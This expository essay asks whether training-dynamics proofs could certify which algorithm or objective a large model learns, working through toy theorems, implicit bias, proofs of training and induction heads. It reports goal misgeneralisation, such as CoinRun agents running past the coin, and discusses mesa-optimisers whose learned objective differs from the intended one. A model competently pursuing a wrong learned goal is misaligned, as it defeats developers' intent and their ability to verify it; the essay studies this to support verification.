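# Can proofs about training dynamics certify the algorithm or objective a large model learns?

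## Gradient training, learned algorithms and learned objectives

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some data, and run a procedure that changes the weights little by little so that the loss falls. Researchers call the path the weights follow, and the mathematics that describes it, training dynamics. For some small and simplified networks, they have proved where that path ends, and in several cases the trained network carries out a textbook statistical algorithm. Such a training-dynamics proof starts from the architecture, the data, the loss, the starting weights and the update rule, and derives properties of the trained network. The question is whether such proofs could ever guarantee which algorithm a large model has learned, or which objective it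 pursues.

The developer chooses only the loss. Training determines the computation that achieves a low loss, and usually more than one computation would do. In a well-known example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained by reward on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score in training, and the agents had learned something close to "go right". Placing the coin randomly in just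 2% of the training levels helped a great deal, but a developer has to know which two goals to distinguish before they can use this fix.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) distinguish capability misgeneralisation, where a system acts incompetently in new conditions, from goal misgeneralisation, where it competently pursues the wrong goal. They draw this distinction because the usual remedies can backfire. If a system plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them with a learned measure of reward, better predictions will make it more competent, but if the learned measure is wrong, they will also make it better at reaching the wrong result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the problem for any learning system, not only for agents trained with reward.

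Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. Another approach is to predict behaviour from the training itself. A proof about training dynamics would do this by deduction, while *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does it by experiment, using more than 100 training pipelines and more than 250 unfamiliar environments for each.

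Ngo, Chan and Mindermann call present networks effectively black boxes, which nobody can formally verify to behave as intended. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) identify complexity as the obstacle to deducing what a network learns. They note that the architecture, data, task and learning rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight at every moment. They also concede that understanding "remains primitive", and the theory they foresee would mostly predict coarse averages, which falls well short of a guarantee about one model's algorithm.

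### How the weights move

Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ records, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction, over and over:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The weights have to start somewhere, and this starting point, the initialisation, is normally a random draw. If the steps shrink towards zero size, the jerky path becomes a smooth one, which obeys a differential equation called gradient flow:

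$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

Suppose a network has a single weight $\theta$, which starts at 0, and its loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, so the gradient is $\theta-3$. Gradient descent with $\eta=0.1$ moves the weight to 0.3, then to 0.57, and so on towards 3. Gradient flow has the exact solution $\theta(t)=3-3e^{-t}$, which gives the weight at every moment and the value it approaches. Most proofs about training dynamics aim for a similar description of networks whose loss is much harder to analyze.

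Theorists often make a second simplification. They replace the training loss, which is an average over a finite set of examples, with the population loss, which is the average over the whole distribution the examples came from. This amounts to assuming unlimited data. The network then has no finite list of examples to memorise, so the analysis doesn't have to account for solutions that memorise the training set.

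### Attention, and learning from a prompt

The networks in question are mostly transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer breaks its input into tokens and represents each as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Its characteristic part is the attention layer, which lets each token collect information from the others. The layer multiplies every token by three weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It then compares one token's query with another token's key, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up, and the resulting score determines how much of the other token's value to add in. With the tokens as the columns of a matrix $E$, the whole operation is

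$$E + W^P W^V E\cdot\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W^K E)^\top W^Q E}{\rho}\right)$$

Here $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ produce the queries, keys and values, $W^P$ maps the result back to token form, and $\rho$ is a scaling constant. The softmax function turns each column of scores into positive fractions that sum to one.

Softmax involves exponentials, and they make the training equations very hard to solve. Linear attention leaves it out. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, also merge the four matrices into two, which gives the form that most of the proofs use:

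$$f(E;\theta) = E + W^{PV}E\cdot\frac{E^\top W^{KQ}E}{\rho}$$

Only sums and products remain. This is a real departure from working language models, though the simplified layer can still do something interesting, namely in-context learning. A model learns in context when it uses examples in its prompt to perform a task, with no change to its weights. Consider this prompt:

2 → 6  
5 → 15  
1 → 3  
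4 →

The right continuation is 12. The rule, "multiply by three", appears only in the prompt, and another prompt might call for multiplying by seven.

A single linear-attention layer can manage it. Let each completed line be a token $(x, y)$, so that the first is $(2, 6)$, and let the last line be $(4, 0)$, with a zero where the answer should go. Choose $W^{PV}$ so that each token's value is just its $y$. Choose $W^{KQ}$ so that the score between a line and the last one is the product of their $x$ entries times 0.1, and let $\rho$ be 3, the number of examples. The layer then writes into the empty slot

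$$\tfrac13\,(6\cdot2 + 15\cdot5 + 3\cdot1)\cdot 0.1\cdot 4 = 12$$

To compute this sum, the layer does the same arithmetic as one step of gradient descent that fits $y = wx$ to the three examples, starting from $w=0$ and using half the average squared error as the loss. At $w=0$ the gradient is $-30$, so a step of size 0.1 brings $w$ to 3, and the prediction for 4 is 12. Gradient descent can therefore appear both in the training that sets the weights and in the computation that the finished network performs on a prompt.

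### Functions, algorithms and objectives

Suppose two people add 47 and 38. One adds the units, writes 5, carries 1 and adds the tens. The other rounds 38 up to 40, adds, and subtracts 2. Both get 85, and their methods agree on every pair of whole numbers. They compute the same function by different algorithms, so an observer can't tell from their answers who used which. A pupil who has memorised a table of sums up to 99 + 99 gives the same answers for sums in the table, but can't answer any others.

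Trained networks can differ in either way. For the prompt above, a statistician would more likely use ordinary least squares, which divides the sum of the products $xy$ by the sum of the squares of $x$. This gives 90/30, so again $w=3$ and the answer is 12. The two methods agree here because the squares of the three inputs average 10 and the layer's step size is one tenth. If we double the three example inputs, keep the rule, and ask about 4 again, least squares still gives 12, but the layer, with the same weights, gives 48. Testing the layer only on prompts like the first would not have revealed this difference.

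An objective is distinct from an algorithm. A chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If the sign of the score is flipped, the program will use the same search to play to lose. Some algorithms, such as column addition, have no objective.

The standard vocabulary for objectives inside trained networks comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without running any search. The person who designed it was the optimiser. Gradient descent is an optimiser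 because it searches through settings of the weights. The paper calls it the base optimiser and calls the loss or reward its base objective. The model it finds is the learned algorithm, which may or may not be an optimiser itself. If it is, it is called a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is the paper's counterpart to "meta", for the layer below), and the criterion it uses to select among its outputs is its mesa-objective.

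The programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Hubinger and his co-authors illustrate the gap with a maze in which an agent earns reward for reaching doors, all of which happen to be red in training. An agent that searches for routes to red things will score perfectly in training, but not if the doors are blue. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this problem as goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies across all the training distributions.

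The 2019 paper also distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, if only the trivial one of doing what it does. A system has a mesa-objective only if it is using that objective. The mesa-objective is therefore more informative in a new environment, but also harder to prove anything about. Hubinger and colleagues described their work as speculative and said that verification methods were hard to apply because nobody had a formal specification of optimisation.

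*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) later applied the terms in a modest way to small transformers that predict the next item in a synthetic sequence. The mesa-optimiser is a gradient-based procedure that fits a linear model to the sequence so far, and the mesa-objective is that model's squared error. This objective can be written down precisely, but it is much simpler than a goal such as reaching coins or doors. Whether it should count as an objective in the sense that worries people is a separate question.

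### Three kinds of theorem

Mathematical results that connect transformers with algorithms differ in how much they establish. The weakest are representation theorems, which show that some setting of the weights makes the network carry out a given algorithm. The sum worked out above is a small example of such a proof. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proved the general version by constructing weights with which one linear-attention layer reproduces a step of gradient descent on a regression problem. The paper remarked that it was not clear whether optimisation finds the weights described in a rival construction. It tested its own construction by experiment, and the trained layers matched it after allowing for harmless rescaling. The experiment is good evidence that training finds such weights, but the theorem does not prove that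 it does.

Much of transformer theory has dealt with what transformers can express more than with what they can learn, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes. Expressivity results are nearly useless for certification. Under mild assumptions, transformers can approximate any function from sequences to sequences, so showing that they can represent a particular algorithm hardly narrows down what a given model is doing.

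A stronger result identifies the weights with the lowest loss and shows that they implement the algorithm. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves this for one layer of linear attention on random regression problems, where the algorithm is a single step of gradient descent adjusted to the distribution of the inputs. The theorem shows that weights implementing this algorithm minimise the loss, but not that training reaches them.

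The four-line prompt shows why. The layer's prediction depends only on the product $ab$, where $a$ is the weight that passes on the $y$ values and $b$ is the weight that scales the scores. The loss is lowest when $ab = 0.1$. If both weights start at zero, changing either one alone leaves the product at zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient flow never moves the weights. Although the lowest-loss weights implement gradient descent, the trained network predicts 0 for every prompt. Nobody would initialise a network in exactly this way, but deeper networks can have many points where the gradient vanishes, known as critical points. For networks of arbitrary depth, Ahn and colleagues could describe only certain critical points, and did not prove that these had the lowest loss. When several settings of the weights tie for the lowest loss, a theorem about the minimum also does not establish which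 of them training will reach.

Only a training-dynamics proof closes these gaps, because it follows the weights from their starting values to their limit. For the same one-layer problem, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow on the population loss, started from a specified family of small weights, converges to weights with the lowest possible loss. They write out the limiting matrices in full, so one can substitute them into the formula for the layer and read off the algorithm. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves an equally strong theorem for a one-layer model that predicts the next item in a sequence. Under one condition on the data, gradient flow produces a mesa-optimiser of the regression kind, which takes one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. The paper also proves that without that condition, the trained model in general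 does not perform plain gradient descent on that problem.

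## What a certificate of a learned algorithm would have to say

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues about one-layer linear attention assumes unlimited data, infinitely small training steps and starting weights from a particular family. Anyone who wants to apply it to a real model has to know whether these conditions hold there. A certificate is a proved statement about a trained model that comes with such conditions attached. In the simplest case, where the trained network $f_\theta$ should agree with a known function $g$, it has the form

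$$\text{if } A \text{ holds, then}\quad \Pr\big[\,|f_\theta(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } X\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

The letter $A$ stands for the assumptions about architecture, data, loss, starting weights and update rule. The brackets contain the guaranteed property, which here is closeness to $g$ but could also be a fact about the weights. $X$ is the set of inputs covered and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The probability is over whatever is random in training, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the examples. With $\delta = 0.01$, a developer who runs the same training procedure a thousand times should expect the property to fail in at most about ten runs.

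A certificate also requires a way to check that $A$ holds for a real training run, which the formula doesn't include. Some assumptions concern the recipe, such as the learning rate or the distribution of the starting weights, and researchers can check these in a good log. Others concern the source of the data. Many proofs assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution, and nobody can use a log to establish anything like that for text from the internet. Simon and colleagues concede that data distributions "have defied simple characterization" even though researchers can inspect every training sample. A theorem with such an assumption remains true, but nobody can use it to certify a language model without first replacing the assumption.

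### Five claims of increasing strength

Consider a network that learns to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 possible questions, and suppose training draws them all equally often. Someone might try to certify any of the following:

1. The loss is low. For instance, the network answers at most 0.1% of the questions wrongly.
2. The outputs are right on the training distribution, which here means all 10,000 questions.
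3. The outputs are right under a stated distribution shift, such as a move to numbers up to 999.
4. The network runs a particular algorithm, such as column addition.
5. The network pursues a particular objective.

A network can have low loss and still give wrong outputs, even on the training distribution. A network that gets everything right except the ten sums from 99 + 90 to 99 + 99 has an error rate of 0.1%. The loss may also measure something other than correctness. A language model trained to predict text full of a popular misconception will lower its loss by repeating it. To show that the outputs are right, a proof based on loss needs a premise such as that the population loss is exactly zero and that only right answers have zero loss.

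No sum in training exceeds 198. A network that adds the two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 200 answers every training question correctly, but gives 10 as the answer to 120 + 90. To cover larger numbers, a certificate has to rule out this algorithm, either because the architecture can't compute it or because training never finds it. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues failed to generalize as intended beyond their training distribution. Training data can also affect which rule a model learns. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite experiments by Qin and colleagues in which the mix of training data determined whether language models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts.

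Even if a network adds every pair of whole numbers correctly, it could be using column addition or rounding and then correcting, because both methods always give the same sums. A limit on the network's size would help a little. A table of all sums up to 999 + 999 has a million entries, so a small enough network can't be storing it, but the network could still be rounding.

Finally, knowing a model's algorithm may not be enough to determine its objective. Suppose someone proves that a maze-solving agent uses breadth-first search, trying all one-step routes, then all two-step routes, and so on until it reaches a cell that passes a test. The same search will find whatever the test picks out. A more detailed certificate could include the test, written as a formula over pixels, but it would then need a premise connecting the formula to things in the maze, such as that all the doors are red.

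Proving one of these claims does not always prove the others. A proof that the adding network computes remainders would certify the algorithm it learned, but it would also imply that the network gets larger sums wrong. A proof that a system pursues the right objective would not show that it does so competently.

### A network with two weights

All the parts of a certificate are visible in a network so small that its training has an exact solution. Let it compute $f(x)=uvx$, with weights $u$ and $v$, and let the target be $f(x)=x$. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the population loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, and gradient flow obeys

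$$\frac{du}{dt}=v(1-uv),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=u(1-uv)$$

Multiply the first equation by $2u$ and the second by $2v$. The right-hand sides become identical, so $u^2$ and $v^2$ grow at the same rate and the difference $c=u^2-v^2$ never changes. Mathematicians call such a quantity a conservation law. Adding the two equations gives

$$\frac{d(u+v)}{dt}=(u+v)(1-uv)$$

If $u+v$ is zero at the start, it therefore stays zero, and the weights slide along the line $u=-v$ to the origin, where the network outputs 0 for every input. From any other start, $u+v$ grows whenever the weights come near the origin, so they can't settle there, and the flow ends at $uv=1$. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) works through this case and combines $uv=1$ with the conserved difference to obtain the endpoint. For a start with $u+v>0$ it is

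$$u_\infty=\sqrt{\frac{c+\sqrt{c^2+4}}{2}},\qquad v_\infty=\frac1{u_\infty}$$

When the weights start at $(2,0)$, $c$ is 4 and they end near $(2.06, 0.49)$. When they start at $(1,0)$, $c$ is 1 and they end near $(1.27, 0.79)$. Both trained networks compute $f(x)=x$.

This certificate of the function is about as good as one could hope for. It covers every real input, its tolerance is zero in the limit, and starting weights drawn from any continuous distribution have zero probability of falling exactly on the bad line. Low loss implies right outputs everywhere because the architecture can represent only straight lines through the origin, and one nonzero example determines such a line. The architectures of larger networks don't provide this guarantee. The exception for bad starts is unavoidable in general because, as *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021)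 points out, the flow never moves if it begins at a critical point.

Real training stops after a finite time, and a certificate that accounts for this is weaker. The error $|uv-1|$ shrinks at the relative rate $u^2+v^2$, which is never less than $|c|$, so after time $t$ it is at most $e^{-|c|t}$ times its starting value. From $(2,0)$ the error is below 0.02 by time 1, while from $(1,0)$ the same bound guarantees this only by time 4. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) identifies a large enough imbalance between the weights as one of two conditions on the start that guarantee exponential convergence. A start at $(1,-0.99)$, very close to the bad line, also reaches $uv=1$ eventually, but first passes near $(0.14, 0)$, and training that stopped there would leave a useless network that outputs 0 for every input. The probability of failure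 in finite time is therefore above zero, and it depends on the length of training and the error tolerance.

Whether the theorem also certifies an algorithm depends on what counts as the same algorithm. One network multiplies by $u = 2.06$ and $v = 0.49$, the other by $u = 1.27$ and $v = 0.79$. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) calls a change of weights a functional symmetry if it leaves the network's function unchanged. The simplest example is scaling $u$ up and $v$ down by the same factor. If a certificate ignores such changes, every good start leads to the same algorithm, which is to multiply by two numbers whose product is 1. This convention is sensible, but the certificate has to state it because the difference between the networks can matter later. If further training adds 0.1 to $v$, the output changes by about $0.21x$ in the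 first network and $0.13x$ in the second.

The conserved quantities determine less when the weight matrices are bigger. Nguyen and Montúfar replace $u$ and $v$ with 2 × 2 matrices and show that the conservation laws narrow the possible endpoints to a one-dimensional family, but not to a single point. The laws still determine the singular values, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs. A theorem of this kind can therefore certify some numerical properties of the weights without determining the weights themselves.

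All of this assumed gradient flow. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, studies the same network with steps of a fixed size $\eta$ and derives an exact rule for what happens to the difference $c$ at each step:

$$c_{\text{new}}=\big(1-\eta^2(uv-1)^2\big)\,c$$

The difference now shrinks a little whenever the error is not zero and the steps are not too large. From $(2,0)$ with $\eta=0.4$, the weights end near $(1.83, 0.55)$, well away from the endpoint that gradient flow predicts, though $uv$ still tends to 1. When $\eta$ exceeds 1, the network also fails to settle on the right function, because no point with $uv=1$ is stable. At $\eta=1.1$ there is a stable cycle in which the network alternates between roughly $f(x)=1.25x$ and $f(x)=0.66x$. The certificate for gradient flow does not predict this, so it has to include the step size among its assumptions.

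Nguyen and Montúfar also tested how well such laws hold in a small language model. They trained a six-layer transformer on Shakespeare's text for 20,000 steps and tracked the matrices that correspond to $u^2-v^2$, along with the corresponding sums, which are not predicted to stay constant. Many of the differences drifted less than the sums, but in two layers this was true of the value and output weights only for the first 5,000 steps. The test was fairly gentle, because it used plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay, dropout or gradient clipping. Still, it shows that researchers can sometimes check an idealisation by measuring one of its consequences during a run.

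### Procedures, finished models and training runs

A proof about gradient flow on the two-weight network certifies a training procedure. It holds before any training happens and applies to all but a fraction $\delta$ of the models the procedure produces. Biderman and colleagues give this generality as a reason to study training and not just one set of weights. But the theorem alone doesn't identify which runs fall in that fraction. A record of the random draws can help. If the log shows that training started at $(2,0)$, we know whether it started on the bad line.

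Certifying one finished model is a different task, and it needs no theory of training. For the two-weight network it is trivial, because it only requires multiplying $u$ and $v$. For a large network it is hard, and researchers approach it by analysing the weights directly. Such a certificate no longer applies once the weights change, whereas a certificate for the training procedure also covers the next model, provided that the procedure still satisfies the certificate's assumptions.

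Cryptographers use "proof of training" in another sense. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training for a method that builds decision trees. The prover first commits to a dataset and a model, which prevents either from being replaced later. An honest prover can then always produce a valid proof, anyone who produces one must know a dataset from which the declared algorithm yields that model, and the proof reveals nothing more about the dataset or the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to further training of an existing language model. If a trainer uses a forbidden example, skips or reorders updates, or changes the training settings, the check fails except with negligible probability.

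This kind of proof matters when the parties don't trust each other. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) distinguishes auditing, where the model provider lets the verifier see the training data, from certification, where the verifier can't see the data and doesn't trust the provider to have followed any prescribed steps.

But a cryptographic proof of this kind establishes only what the trainer did. If Langosco and colleagues had produced one for their CoinRun agents, it would have confirmed the levels, the reward and the updates, but the agents would still have run past the coin. A theorem about training dynamics connects a procedure with a result, but gives no evidence that a particular company followed the procedure. Together, the two could in principle certify a model whose weights and data stay private.

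Proving a large model's training run takes too much computation to be practical for now. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as orders of magnitude more complex to prove than a single use of a model, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a modest image network. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove.

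Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by leaving the training run out of the proof. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the trainer proves how those weights score on them. Because the weights are fixed before the auditor chooses, the trainer can't tune the model to the test. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Of the five claims, the resulting certificate establishes the one about loss, and only for the auditor's sequences. It applies to one finished model (strictly, a copy with its weights rounded to integers), although the paper's title includes the phrase "proof of training".

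### Guarantees and accurate averages

A certificate is a worst-case statement about whatever it covers, but most successful predictions about deep learning are not worst-case statements. Biderman and colleagues note that developers can predict a language model's final training loss fairly accurately from its size and computing budget, and that laboratories plan training runs using these forecasts. Simon and colleagues expect the theory they call learning mechanics to favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

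Proofs and forecasts can each be useless for the other's purpose. A proof that the adding network errs on at most 40% of questions might hold for every start but be too weak to be useful. A forecast of a 0.1% error rate might be exactly right without showing whether the errors are scattered or all fall on sums that begin with 99. Averages can also hide what happens during training. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which a smooth overall loss curve concealed sudden improvements in particular skills.

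Averaging over random starts hardly makes sense for claims about algorithms, since there is no halfway point between column addition and a lookup table. A theory could at most give the frequency of each. This matters in practice because Biderman and colleagues point to evidence that, near the thresholds where abilities emerge, models trained from different random seeds fall into clusters that generalise differently and have different internal mechanisms. If a theorem established that 80% of runs produce one algorithm and 20% another, the owner of a single expensive model would still have to inspect it to find out which one it had learned.

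Certifying an objective requires even stricter coverage of inputs. Suppose a system's objective makes it act wrongly in only one situation in a million. This raises its average error rate by at most one in a million, which no forecast of average performance would detect. A certificate that rules out such an objective may have some probability of failure over random initializations, but it must hold for every input in its range.

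## How training chooses among solutions that fit the data equally well

The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues learned something close to "go right", although "get the coin" would have earned the same reward in training. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. It is called implicit because nobody writes it into the loss; it comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the update rule. A proof that certifies behaviour outside the training data without inspecting the finished network therefore has to follow the weights during training.

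### One training input, two models

Suppose every training input is the pair $(1,1)$ and the target is always 1. A linear model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, so it fits the data perfectly whenever $w_1+w_2=1$. The weights $(1,0)$, $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(7,-6)$ all do this, but for the input $(1,0)$ they predict 1, 0.5 and 7.

Let the weights start at $(0.01,\,0.0001)$, let the loss be $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, and write $r=1-w_1-w_2$ for the error that remains. Gradient flow gives

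$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=r,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=r$$

Both weights grow at the same rate, so their difference stays at 0.0099. Training ends when they add up to 1, at $w_1=(1+0.0099)/2\approx0.505$ and $w_2\approx0.495$.

Now write each weight as a square, $w_i=u_i^2$, and train $u_1$ and $u_2$ instead. If they start at 0.1 and 0.01, the weights are the same as before, and so are the predictions and the loss. But the chain rule now gives

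$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=2r\,u_i,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{dw_i}{dt}=4r\,w_i$$

In the squared model, each weight grows in proportion to its own size, so the ratio $w_1/w_2$ stays at 100. Training ends at $w_1=100/101\approx0.990$ and $w_2=1/101\approx0.010$. Training added about 0.495 to each weight in the linear model, but multiplied each by about 99 in the squared model. The two models make the same predictions on all the training data, but for the input $(1,0)$ the linear model predicts 0.505 and the squared model predicts 0.990.

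If we swap the two starting weights, the linear model ends at $(0.495,\,0.505)$ and its prediction for $(1,0)$ hardly changes. The squared model ends at $(0.010,\,0.990)$, so its prediction falls from 0.990 to 0.010. The linear model is easy to certify because its prediction for $(1,0)$ ends within $s$ of 0.5 whenever both starting weights lie between $-s$ and $s$. Smaller starting weights don't make the squared model easier to certify, because its final prediction depends only on their ratio. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ start as independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, $w_1$ ends above 0.9 in about a fifth of runs and below 0.1 in another fifth, however narrow the distribution.

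### A copying task with a shortcut

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, prove a theorem about a choice of this kind in a transformer. Their network reads a sequence in which one token, the trigger, occurs twice. It has to predict the token that followed the trigger the first time. In this example the trigger is X:

k m d X p a r w X →

The right answer is p. A network can find it by looking for the earlier X and copying the token after it, and a mechanism that does this is called an induction head. But p is also the middle token of the sequence. The last X is token 9 and p is token 5, so a network could instead add one to the last position, halve the result and copy the token there. Kawata and colleagues call this a positional shortcut.

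Every training sequence has as many irrelevant tokens before the first trigger as between the first answer and the second trigger. If this number, the gap, is $\ell$, the second trigger is at position $2\ell+3$ and the answer at position $\ell+2$. Both algorithms therefore get every training sequence right, whatever mixture of gaps the data contain. They disagree once the first trigger moves:

k X p m d a r w X →

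An induction head still gives p, but the shortcut gives d.

The network has a single softmax attention layer. The vector for each token records its position, its identity and the identity of the token before it. All weights start at zero. Training takes one gradient step on the value matrix, then one very large step on a matrix that merges the queries and keys. Kawata and colleagues call this an "early-phase" simplification of gradient descent. The first steps already contain a signal about which input features are useful, and a single step from zero has an explicit formula, unlike a long training run. After the step on the value matrix, the network favours tokens that occur in its prompt, and the step on the merged matrix determines which of them it attends to.

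### Why the variety of gaps matters

Leaving out some cross terms, the merged matrix after its one step is a sum of two parts, one of which contains the shortcut. For each gap $\ell$ in the training data, this part links position $2\ell+3$ to the middle of the sequence with strength proportional to $q_\ell/(2\ell+3)$, where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with that gap. The strength is divided by the sequence length, $2\ell+3$, because untrained attention spreads evenly over all the tokens, so the right token has little influence in a long sequence.

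The other part is the induction head, which links a trigger to any token that follows the same trigger. This link doesn't depend on the gap, so all the training sequences with a given trigger strengthen the same link. If there are $m$ possible triggers, though, each receives only a share $1/m$ of the total. The shortcut and the induction head therefore compete with strengths

$$\max_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{2\ell+3}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1m\sum_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{2\ell+3}$$

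With two triggers and every gap equal to 3, the shortcut has strength $1/9\approx0.111$ and the induction head has half of that, so training favors the shortcut. If gaps from 3 to 8 are equally common, the strongest shortcut link falls to 0.019 and the induction head falls only to 0.038, so training favors the induction head. Kawata and colleagues trained networks in both settings with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and found the same pattern in the weights. When every gap was 3, the shortcut link from position 9 to position 5 dominated. When gaps ranged from 3 to 8, the shortcut links were spread out and weak, and the induction link dominated.

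They summarise the diversity of the gaps in a single number, the max-sum ratio:

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

(Replacing $2\ell+3$ by $\ell$ changes the ratio by at most a constant factor.) With only one gap, $R$ is 1. For gaps 3 to 8 it is 0.27, and for gaps 10 to 15 it is 0.20, because longer gaps differ less from each other in $1/\ell$. For training on the population loss, the theorem gives two thresholds, both of order $1/m$. If $R$ is below one of them, the trained network gives the right answer for every arrangement of the triggers that fits into its maximum length, including those with unequal gaps. If $R$ is above the other, the network fails on some arrangements. The proof of failure constructs a sequence whose irrelevant tokens are all the same, and the network outputs that token.

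The CoinRun developers could fix their agents by adding levels in which the two goals required different actions. In the copying task, however, a network that used the shortcut would have perfect training accuracy at any value of $R$, so more variety affects which algorithm the network learns only through implicit bias. The max-sum ratio also measures diversity only with respect to this one shortcut. Somebody would first have to think of any other shortcut and then work out the corresponding ratio.

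Kawata and colleagues also ask which training data would produce an induction head with the least computation, given that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length. They set the threshold at exactly $1/m$. With ten triggers and equally common gaps from 1 upwards, $R$ reaches one tenth only when the data include all gaps up to 12,367. If the gaps start at 10, the 17 gaps from 10 to 26 are enough. The distribution that requires the least computation uses only the gaps from 1 to $m$ and makes each gap's frequency proportional to its length, so that $q_\ell/\ell$ is the same for all of them. The theorem doesn't quite cover this distribution, because its proof assumes that all gaps are at least 4.

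### From the theorem to a certificate

The theorem guarantees right outputs under a stated distribution shift, and its proof also identifies the algorithm, because it calculates how much attention each token receives. To use it as a certificate for one network, however, a developer needs the actual thresholds, and "of order $1/m$" doesn't determine them. If we put two triggers into the inequalities in the paper's appendix, they guarantee an induction head only when the ratio is below roughly 0.02, and only for a large enough vocabulary. In the experiment with gaps 3 to 8, the induction link already dominated at 0.27. The theorem is right about the direction of the effect and how it scales with $m$, but as a guarantee for small networks it is far too cautious. (Readers who check the appendix will find the condition for success printed with its inequality reversed. The proof underneath uses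 the right one.)

A second theorem assumes a finite sample instead of unlimited data. For a fixed number of triggers, it requires the number of training sequences to grow at least as fast as the fifth power of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the fifth power is about $3\times10^{23}$. A sample that large is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

The experiments suggest that much less data is enough. Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer network on 8,192 sequences for each of the 78 ranges of gaps that start and end between 3 and 15, and tested each network on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. Accuracy tended to rise with the longest training gap, and with more triggers the networks needed a wider range to succeed, as the theorem predicts. Some networks made errors by copying the middle token, as the shortcut would, and others by copying the token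 at the position that is right for the shortest training gap, regardless of where the second trigger was. Both errors became rarer as the range widened. The test sequences had the same total lengths as the training sequences, so the experiment covers a narrower shift than the theorem does.

A further experiment dropped most of the simplifications. It trained all the weights of a three-layer transformer at once, using AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. The transformer had separate query and key matrices and no built-in record of the previous token. Training used 32,768 sequences with one trigger and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and stopped once accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90%. Again, networks trained on more varied gaps did better on unequal gaps and made fewer positional errors, but the transition was less sharp. This is evidence that the mechanism in the proof also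 operates in more realistic training. It doesn't extend the guarantee, because the theorem describes a network after exactly two updates and the three-layer network had many more.

### How the two layers of an induction head form

In the one-layer theorem, each token's vector already includes the identity of the previous token. An ordinary transformer needs an additional layer to get this information. In the first layer, each token attends to the one before it and stores a copy. In the second, the final X attends to p, the token whose stored copy is X. Neither layer is useful without the other, so it isn't obvious that gradient descent would find the combination.

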